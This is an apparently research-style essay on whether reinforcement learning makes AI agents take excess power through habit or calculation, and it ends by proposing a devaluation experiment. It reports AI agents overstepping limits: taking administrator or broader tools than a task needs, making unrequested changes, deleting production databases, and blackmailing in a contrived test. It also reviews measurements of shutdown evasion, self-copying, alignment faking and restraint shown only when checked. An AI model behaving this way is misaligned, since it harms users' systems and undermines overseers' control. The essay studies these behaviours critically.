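Researchers have mostly measured power-related behaviour in two ways. Some give a model a written scenario and grade its answer for reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown or deceiving people. Others give an agent several tools and record whether it picks a more powerful one than the task needs. The second test comes much closer to measuring excess power, but the best comparison of one model at different stages of training uses the first.

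### One model at sixteen checkpoints

InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written tasks that test a language model for six categories of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5, so a single answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

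Yufei He and colleagues introduced the test in their 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, which compared reinforcement-trained models with others. Such a comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models usually also differ in pretraining, size and earlier fine-tuning.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by following one model through its training. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 published checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3. The checkpoints cover supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. Some of the results, with GPT-4o as the judge, were:

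| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2% | 28–50% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RLVR step 450 | 35.5% | 25–46% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| RLVR step 1375 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
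| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as a rise during preference training and early RLVR, followed by a fall. The rise during early RLVR is doubtful, because the rate had already reached 38.2% before RLVR began and the nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%. The peak at step 200 is six answers above the preference-trained model, but the checkpoints on either side are no higher than that model. A simpler reading is that preference training raised the rate, the first 450 steps of RLVR barely changed it, and the remaining steps cut it by more than two thirds.

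The fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 answers changed from instrumental to not instrumental and only 3 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's p-values are inconsistent. Its abstract gives 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same comparisons. All four are below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but it makes the exact figures less reliable.

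The rate also fell in the version with 32 billion weights, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final model. Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two checkpoints, so nobody knows whether its rate rose in between. The larger model had the higher rate at both checkpoints.

### How much the scores can bear

InstrumentalEval measures a model's written reasoning. No agent in it obtains a password or keeps a permission, and none of its six categories covers taking more access than a task needs. Some prompts also encourage the behaviour they test for, so a model that suggests something covert may just be answering the question. One asks a model organising a climate conference how it would handle sceptics who plan to attend, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

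The judging is a bigger problem. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of the labels on average. A judge that marked every answer as not instrumental would have agreed with GPT-4o about as often. Its agreement would have been 75% after supervised fine-tuning, 54% at step 200 and 88% for the final model, because those are the shares of answers GPT-4o marked as not instrumental. Gemini's actual agreement was 75%, 55% and 88%, and at the other checkpoints it was also within four points of what such a judge would get.

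So either Gemini's grades showed almost no instrumental reasoning at any stage, or the agreement figures contain an error. Either way, the whole trajectory depends on GPT-4o's grades. Alparslan and colleagues find the high agreement on the final model somewhat reassuring, but it probably just reflects the fall in GPT-4o's rate and so isn't independent evidence. GPT-4o's grades could still reflect a real change, since it graded every checkpoint by the same instructions. People would have to grade a sample of the answers to find out what that change was.

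Longer answers could also lower the measured rate. The researchers cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens, and a reasoning model can easily use that many before it reaches a decision. Reinforcement learning on hard problems often lengthens a model's reasoning. If that happened here, the judge would have seen less and less of what the later checkpoints finally proposed, and the rate could drop even if the proposals didn't change. The paper's list of limitations doesn't mention this. Raising the limit and regrading the first and last checkpoints would settle the question with little extra work.

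The models also always wrote their most probable next token, which can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of an instrumental answer to a prompt falls from 55% to 45%, the recorded result might flip from yes to no, even though the model would still give that answer nearly half the time under ordinary sampling.

To check whether the tone of the prompts explained the result, Alparslan and colleagues adjusted the scores to remove a pattern associated with harmful wording. The average score at every checkpoint did not change, to three decimal places. That would happen automatically if the method subtracted each checkpoint's average first and restored it afterwards, so no other result may have been possible. Tone is an unlikely explanation anyway, because every checkpoint received the same prompts.

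### What a fall means for the lock-in view

Even if the drop from 38.2% to 11.8% during RLVR is real, it probably doesn't contradict the crudest version of the lock-in view, in which rewarded tactics only accumulate and a trait spread by reinforcement stays common. It would do so only if RLVR had been rewarding the trait, and it probably hadn't, because a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem gives a model no reason to copy itself or avoid shutdown. When a habit is equally common in successes and failures, the policy-gradient rule by itself predicts neither a rise nor a fall.

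The result therefore counts against the claim, sometimes read into instrumental convergence, that RLVR makes models more inclined towards power whatever the tasks are. The result leaves open what happens when broad access helps an agent finish its training tasks, which is the case the argument from rewarded habits is about. In the same family of models, vigji also found no increase in reward-seeking after RLVR, so Olmo 3's training run may have been mild.

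One possible explanation for the fall is Alparslan and colleagues' suggestion that RLVR concentrates probability on the kind of reasoning a checker rewards. This would suppress other kinds of text, making them less likely while the network keeps the ability to produce them. Sampling the final model a few hundred times on each prompt would show how rare the instrumental answers have become. A clear fall like this one would also be a good test case for Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition.

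### Reinforcing restraint

If entrenchment preserves whatever training rewarded, a developer should be able to entrench good behaviour too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) reports a test of something close to this. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations they had written to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about irreversible harm and awareness of unequal power. They rewarded answers that showed the traits. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

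The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests it had not trained on, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. The 44 included Machiavelli, a collection of text adventure games that tracks how often a player seeks power or harms others, and PropensityBench, which puts agents under pressure and gives them the option of using harmful tools.

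A control run shows that the reward mattered. It used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and it produced no significant improvement on any of the ten tests compared. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of cheating on code. This is some of the best evidence that a reinforced tendency, in this case a good one, can spread far beyond the tasks on which it was rewarded.

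Part of the improvement comes from the trait-trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of the alignment prompts, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But among prompts that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

The trait-trained model's good behaviour was also harder to undo. An instruction to act as a careless medical adviser cut the baseline model's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but it cut the trait-trained model's score only from 0.46 to 0.34. An instruction to act as a careful adviser helped both models equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't become less responsive to instructions in general.

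The researchers then fine-tuned the trait-trained model and a model without any reinforcement learning on bad medical advice. The damage spread less to other subjects in the trait-trained model, whose score on one general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. Plasticity loss is an unlikely explanation, because the trait-trained model did learn the bad advice. Its score on the main health test fell by 0.31, almost as far as the other model's, which fell by 0.35.

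This last comparison used a model trained without reinforcement learning, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the resistance might come from reinforcement learning of any kind. That would make entrenchment more worrying, because long training would also protect habits that nobody meant to teach. In their summary, they suggest that reinforcement learning may be a way to entrench beneficial "personas", the characters that a model takes on. They also warn that developers should study how to prevent undesired personas from becoming entrenched.

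OpenAI has not published its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, attempted a replication with open models and their own data. Their run was small, with 100 updates of 512 attempts each. The main results replicated on GPT-OSS-20B. The traits carried over to new subjects, scores on alignment tests improved, and harmful instructions had less effect. Results on two other open models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien think that their synthetic conversations may have been too poor to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Either explanation could be right, but one clear success in three models means the effect depends on conditions that nobody has identified.

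None of this work measured whether the models take less access on ordinary tasks. A model can be truthful and open to correction and still take administrator rights because it is convenient.

### Tools with more privilege than the task needs

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured that more directly in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks. Each comes with three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job alone. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write straight to the database and bypass the checks.

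If every tool works on the first call, this is a critical access problem. In the main setting, however, the first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, and the benchmark counts an agent as over-privileged if it calls a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

By that measure, six of eleven models were over-privileged in more than 30% of tasks. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%), had the highest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

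The timing of these choices is better evidence about habit than the totals are. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool on its first call in only 5 of the 544 tasks. In 13 tasks it did so after one standard tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. An agent that routinely took broad access first would show the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 mostly began with narrow access and escalated when that seemed not to work. This is at least a response to evidence, though a temporary outage is poor evidence that a task needs more authority.

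The measure also misses escalation by agents that try each of the three standard tools once and then turn to a powerful one, even though repeating any of the standard calls would have worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, therefore also counted the tasks that agents completed without any powerful tool.

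Eight models ran the same tasks with a label added to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". These labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels about response times did not reduce them. However, most models mainly delayed escalating to powerful tools until they had tried the standard ones. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

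Much of the over-privileged choice in these models resembles the Einstellung effect in Luchins's students, in that a reminder and some relevant information reduce it. But even with both, the agent failed to finish safely about half the time in the best case.

### When the broader tool is more convenient

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in ten newer models. In one test, agents chose a "skill", a written guide to a type of task, from a library of twenty. They picked too broad a skill or gave no usable answer in 36% to 53% of cases. In a separate test, agents received the right skill and chose tools for the task. They picked tools outside the minimal set in 44% to 61% of cases.

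These figures probably overstate excess power. In the tool test, any tool outside the minimal set counts as over-privilege, even if it is as harmless as the tools in the set. Li and colleagues write that failures always go towards more privilege, but their definition of failure excludes choices that were too narrow or incomplete. The published percentages imply that such choices made up between 17% and 29% of answers in the tool test.

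The study clearly shows the effect of convenience. Broader tools in this benchmark often need fewer details, such as a folder name or an account number. Gemini 3 Flash failed 4.5% of plain requests, but 97.8% of requests where the broader tool needed less input. All ten models failed at least 75% of this second kind of request.

If the models took broad access as a fixed routine, their choices wouldn't depend so heavily on how much typing it saved. They seem to weigh effort against privilege and give privilege little weight, as one would expect from training that penalizes length or failure but not access. They could also have picked up the same preference from ordinary programming text, where people often take shortcuts.

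How often a model takes more access than it needs depends on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in less than 10% of ToolPrivBench tasks and 56% of FORTIS tool choices. The benchmarks differ in what they count, how tempting the broad option is, and whether the agent can see a tool fail.

### Coding agents that do more than they were asked

An agent can also exceed its authority by doing things nobody asked for, even without choosing a more powerful tool. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) calls this overeager behaviour and tests for it in 500 harmless programming scenarios, with about 7,500 runs of four commercial and open coding agents. Claude Code never showed this behaviour when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did 17.1% of the time when that statement was removed from the same scenarios. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on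 every underlying model that Qu could compare across agents.

*SNARE* (2026) adaptively generated new scenarios to draw out the same behaviour and found it in 19.5% of runs. That isn't the rate in everyday work, because the method searches for scenarios that cause trouble. In one example, a user asked only for a database migration, and the agents copied the live connection details into the script when they could have referred to a stored setting.

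These rates only partly reflect excess power, since an agent may not need extra access to make an unrequested change to a file. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) partly addresses this by scoring how far an action went beyond what the user had authorised separately from how serious and reversible it was. An agent that reads one unauthorised file therefore scores very differently from one that deletes a backup.

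### Why the rates don't reveal the cause

All of these benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning raised or lowered the rates. The existing before-and-after results come from training aimed at the problem. Yang and colleagues trained models to prefer the lower-privilege tool and to escalate only when necessary, and report a large drop in over-privileged choices with little loss of general ability. Parkinson and colleagues describe a later study that used reinforcement learning on a model with 4 billion weights, after which an instruction to use least privilege helped more than before. These results weaken the premise that later training leaves the habit in place, at least when developers know what to train against. But Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably carry over to the choice of tools.

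Even comparing one model at different stages of training could mislead. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced some odd behaviours of a Gemini model, including blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the "teacher" model that wrote its supervised fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher answer them removed the behaviour, while deleting the prompts did not. If a reinforcement-trained teacher had a habit of taking broad access, its student might have it before the student's own reinforcement learning began. If the rate of that habit then stayed flat across the student's training, the comparison would miss the effect of the teacher's reinforcement learning.

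Real incidents are even harder to interpret. Coding agents have deleted records and wiped databases in live systems, which leads people to ask why the agent had that access or chose to use it. Suppose a habitual agent takes administrator rights on 90% of all tasks, while a calculating agent takes them on 90% of the tasks where they save effort and hardly ever otherwise. If the incident happened on a task where the rights saved effort, both agents were equally likely to cause it, so the incident doesn't help distinguish habit from calculation. The agent might also have copied an earlier command in its transcript or followed a careless instruction.

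Incidents are also a biased sample. People investigate the session in which an agent destroyed a database, but never see the thousands in which the same agent took the same access rights and nothing went wrong, or completed the task without them. The agent's written reasoning may help, but a model can give a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway.

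## Experiments that would separate habit from calculation

A habitual agent and a calculating one can take the same administrator rights on the same task, so a record of their actions isn't enough to distinguish them. Psychologists face the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects food and wants it, or because it has pressed the lever many times. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the reward worthless after training and checks whether the rat still presses the lever.

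### Making the reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the first food and the others an equally strong aversion to the second. In a later test where no food arrived, the rats with an aversion to the lever's own food pressed less. They couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. Psychologists call this kind of behavior goal-directed, and use the word habit for behavior that continues after its reward has lost its value.

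Later experiments found that rats with much more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this with two ways of valuing an action. Tree search works through the consequences each time:

value of pressing = probability that pressing leads to food × current value of the food

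Caching stores one number for each action, learned from past rewards, with no record of what the reward was. Suppose a rat always gets food worth 1 when it presses a lever, and the food then becomes worthless. Tree search immediately multiplies the probability of food (1) by its new value (0) and gets 0. The cached value stays at 1 until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

In Daw and colleagues' model, the brain relies on either tree search or cached values, depending on which gives the less uncertain estimate. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early. But each step of the search adds some error, and after long training the cached values can become more reliable. Rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. There is weaker evidence that the action closest to the reward,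 entering the food tray, also stayed sensitive. An AI agent usually requests administrator rights several steps before it finishes a task, so by analogy the request could plausibly be a habit.

Policy-gradient training is model-free, meaning that it reinforces actions without building a model of their consequences, but the agents it produces aren't necessarily habitual. Researchers often equate habits with model-free learning, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that newer accounts question this and link habits to repetition instead. A language model can also reason about consequences in text before it acts, whatever its training method.

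### Habits are hard to produce in people

Extensive training has rarely produced the same effect in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts, two of which tried to reproduce the only published success. In one of these, participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or popcorn for either one day (about 2,100 presses on average) or three (about 11,400). Each participant then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Both groups pressed less for that snack afterward, and the extra practice made no detectable difference.

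De Wit and colleagues also point out that the test alone doesn't show whether someone who keeps responding for a worthless reward has a strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

People who keep pressing for a devalued reward may also still want it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Of 107 students, 36 changed their pressing relatively little. Such students were less common after three days of training (12 of 52) than after one (24 of 55), the opposite of what a theory of habit predicts. These 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other students did, so some of them had probably misunderstood the change.

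Time pressure may reveal habits that people otherwise override. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised matching four pictures to four keys, some of them for 4,000 trials. The researchers then swapped two of the keys. The heavily practised group pressed the old keys more often than a briefly trained group, but only when they had too little time to prepare. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), Rafei, Suddell and colleagues gave two groups the same six days of training, then tested one with devaluation and the other with swapped responses. The two tests gave different results under the same time pressure, so researchers can't assume the tests are interchangeable.

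The Einstellung effect, by contrast, can appear after a single practice problem. This makes sense because Luchins's students could overlook a better method without becoming insensitive to the value of the result. They still wanted the right answer, and the long recipe still produced it. A water-jar test can therefore show that an agent takes more access than it needs, but the experimenter has to change what that access is worth to find out whether the cause is a habit.

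### Devaluation tests on artificial agents

Researchers have run devaluation tests on simulated agents. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) changed the value of an agent's food from 1 to −1 after different amounts of training, to check a model of the rat experiments. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated robot trained by deep reinforcement learning, and studied how behaviour shifts with repetition from slow and goal-directed to fast and habitual.

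Han and colleagues' agent forms a habitual intention from what it sees and a goal-directed one from what it is trying to reach. It then averages the two, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is that intention's uncertainty. If both start with a σ of 0.5, they count equally. If practice reduces the habitual σ to 0.1, the habitual intention's weight rises from 4 to 100, and it supplies 96% of the average. Han and colleagues built both kinds of intention into the agent, so their work suggests how such a design could shift towards habit with practice but leaves open whether an ordinary language model would do the same.

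Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for language-model agents. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, devalue the reward, and then test both copies without feedback. They found no such test in the 43 studies they reviewed, though they searched mainly for work that applies psychiatric terms to machines. To distinguish strong habit from weak goal-directed control, they would also check whether the agent retains the link between each response and the reward it earns. If the agent's network has a separable pathway from cue to response, they would silence that pathway and test whether the agent becomes sensitive to the reward's value.

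Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 is probably the closest completed equivalent. When they changed a late checkpoint's beliefs about what its grader rewarded, its rate of promise-breaking changed too, as one would expect from a calculating agent. But they had not first trained it in a routine that they could then make worthless.

### A proposed water-jar test for power

Combining Luchins's design with devaluation can test whether an agent takes access out of habit. The experiment described here is a proposal, and its settings are illustrative.

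Researchers would start with one open model, small enough to train many times, and show it demonstrations in which an administrator account and a read-only account succeed equally often. They would then train copies of it with RLVR on tasks that involve reading files on a server. A correct result would earn a reward of 1, with no penalty for using either account. For the administrator group, the read-only account would always fail with "permission denied". For the control group, either account would work. The groups would differ only in these permissions. This follows Schulz and Scheuber's advice to give the control group the same history without the suspected cause.

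Both groups would then work on new servers, where either account can read the file they need. An agent would count as overusing access if it requested administrator rights before trying the read-only account. Researchers should test the starting model too, because the control group could also come to use one account more often during training.

The administrator group would have good reason to expect the read-only account to fail, just as Luchins's students had good reason to expect the recipe to work. Each test task should therefore display the file's permissions, which show that read-only access is enough. A calculating agent that understands this neither gains nor loses anything by taking administrator rights, so the plain test can't separate calculation from habit.

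Attaching a penalty to administrator rights can separate habit from calculation. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the read-only account will fail, and that a failure would reduce its expected reward by 0.1. Administrator rights are then worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to it. A calculating agent should still take them when the penalty is 0.01 and stop when it is 0.2, while a habitual agent should take them in both cases. The prompt would state the penalty, and the agent would get no feedback during the test. One version should describe the penalty as a deduction from the agent's score and another as a loss to the user, since an agent may care about one and not the other.

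Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' results show why it is essential to check each agent's understanding. In a separate session, researchers would ask a copy of each agent what disadvantages administrator access has and which account can read the file. An agent that answers incorrectly may be calculating from false beliefs.

In another arm, the prompt would tell the agent to look for the simplest way to do the task. In the last arm, both groups would train further on tasks where the server refuses administrator requests and the agent earns a reward only by using the read-only account.

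| Arm | Habit | Calculation | Lost ability to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain test | Administrator group overuses access more than the control group, especially after long training | Little difference between groups once both know that read-only access is enough | No clear prediction |
| Price on administrator access | Overuse continues even at a high price | Overuse stops when the price exceeds the expected benefit | No clear prediction |
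| Warning to look for the simplest way | Overuse falls if the agent had not been looking | Little change, unless the agent infers that simplicity will be rewarded | No clear prediction |
| More training on narrow access | Overuse falls gradually, once read-only access has succeeded often enough | Overuse falls quickly but returns where broad access seems to pay | Overuse barely falls, and the agent is also slow to learn an unrelated tool |

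The last column is mostly empty because the first three arms don't change the network's weights, so they can't test its ability to learn.

The warning arm is the least useful for separating habit from calculation. In work by Parkinson and colleagues, an instruction to use the least privilege necessary cut the share of tasks in which Qwen3-30B-A3B used powerful tools prematurely from 63% to 21%. An agent could respond this way because the instruction prompted it to look for alternatives or because the agent learned from it what the user wanted.

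Further training can also reduce overuse. Yang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0% using demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning that penalised early escalation. The proposed test should measure overuse throughout this training, since the predictions differ mainly in how fast overuse falls.

Building on Hardwick and colleagues' result, researchers could also repeat the price arm with the agent's reasoning limited to a few tokens. If the agent responds to the price only when it can reason at length, it may have a habit that it normally overrides. But it may also need more reasoning to take the price into account, so the control group should have the same limit.

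### How many agents the test needs

Suppose the administrator group overuses access in 30% of runs and the control group in 10%. The control figure is realistic, since Parkinson and colleagues found that two Qwen models used a powerful tool in 6% and 8% of tasks when no tool failed. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (power). The number of independent runs needed in each group is then approximately

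n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.04 = 58.8, or about 60 runs per group. Detecting a difference between 20% and 10% would take about 200. If the researchers made three main comparisons and divided the 5% between them, the original 60 would rise to about 80.

Sixty tests of one trained agent would measure how that agent behaves, but not what the training tends to produce, because they all use the same weights. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that identical training could produce one agent that switched tools and another that didn't. If each agent either always or never overuses access, a second test of the same agent adds no information, and the experiment needs 60 separate training runs per group.

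If agents are less consistent, repeated tests help. With m tests per agent, the number of training runs needed is

k = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Here ρ is the correlation between tests of the same agent, from 0 (no more alike than tests of different agents) to 1 (always the same result). With 20 tests per agent and n = 60, the requirements are:

| Correlation between tests of one agent | Training runs per group |
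|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 60 |

If tests of the same agent have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred of them provide about as much information as two independent observations. In most of the chest-game runs, the agent learned to switch on every rule or on none, so researchers should plan for a high correlation until a pilot shows otherwise. They can reuse each trained agent in the plain, price and warning arms, which saves a great deal of training.

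A large and consistent effect would need fewer runs. In an earlier preprint, Schulz and Scheuber trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. By chance, all 16 pairs would favor the same kind of copy, whichever it was, only about 3 times in 100,000. Planning on an effect this consistent would be risky. De Wit and colleagues calculated from the earlier snack study that 16 participants in total would be enough, used at least 24 per group because small studies can exaggerate effects, and still found no effect.

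### What could mislead the experimenters

Irrelevant details in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour. When Parkinson and colleagues added response times to the descriptions of tools, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of premature escalation rose from 18.6% to 30.7%, probably in large part because the model ended fewer tasks without calling any tool. The price arm therefore needs a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the price, and several wordings of each prompt. Researchers should also report how many tasks each agent completed, because an agent that gives up takes no excess access.

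An agent may also notice that it is being tested. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, argues that models' behaviour depends strongly on which authority they believe is judging them. Mixing the test tasks with ordinary work would make the tests harder to recognise. Researchers could also vary whether the prompt mentions an automated grader, a human reviewer or no one. If an agent showed restraint only when it expected a check, that would be evidence of calculation, but developers want restraint that doesn't depend on being checked.

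Copying from the transcript is easier to rule out, by starting each test in a new session without notes from earlier ones. Schulz and Scheuber also suggest testing a "told copy", which is the starting model with the training history in its prompt but no training on it. If the told copy overuses administrator access as much as the trained agents do, their overuse could come from a reasonable inference that such access is usually necessary. If a penalty for using access then stops the told copy but not the trained agents, training has had an effect that the information alone did not. Researchers would first have to confirm that the starting model can make use of the training history in its prompt.

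Finally, an agent may take the broad route because it can't use the narrow one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. The initial demonstrations reduce this risk, but an agent could lose the skill during training. Researchers should therefore include some extinction problems, where the server refuses administrator access and the read-only account works. If an agent solves these, inability doesn't explain why it takes administrator rights whenever they are available. If it fails them, it may have forgotten how to use the read-only account, and its overuse of administrator rights on the other tasks would be weak evidence of habit.
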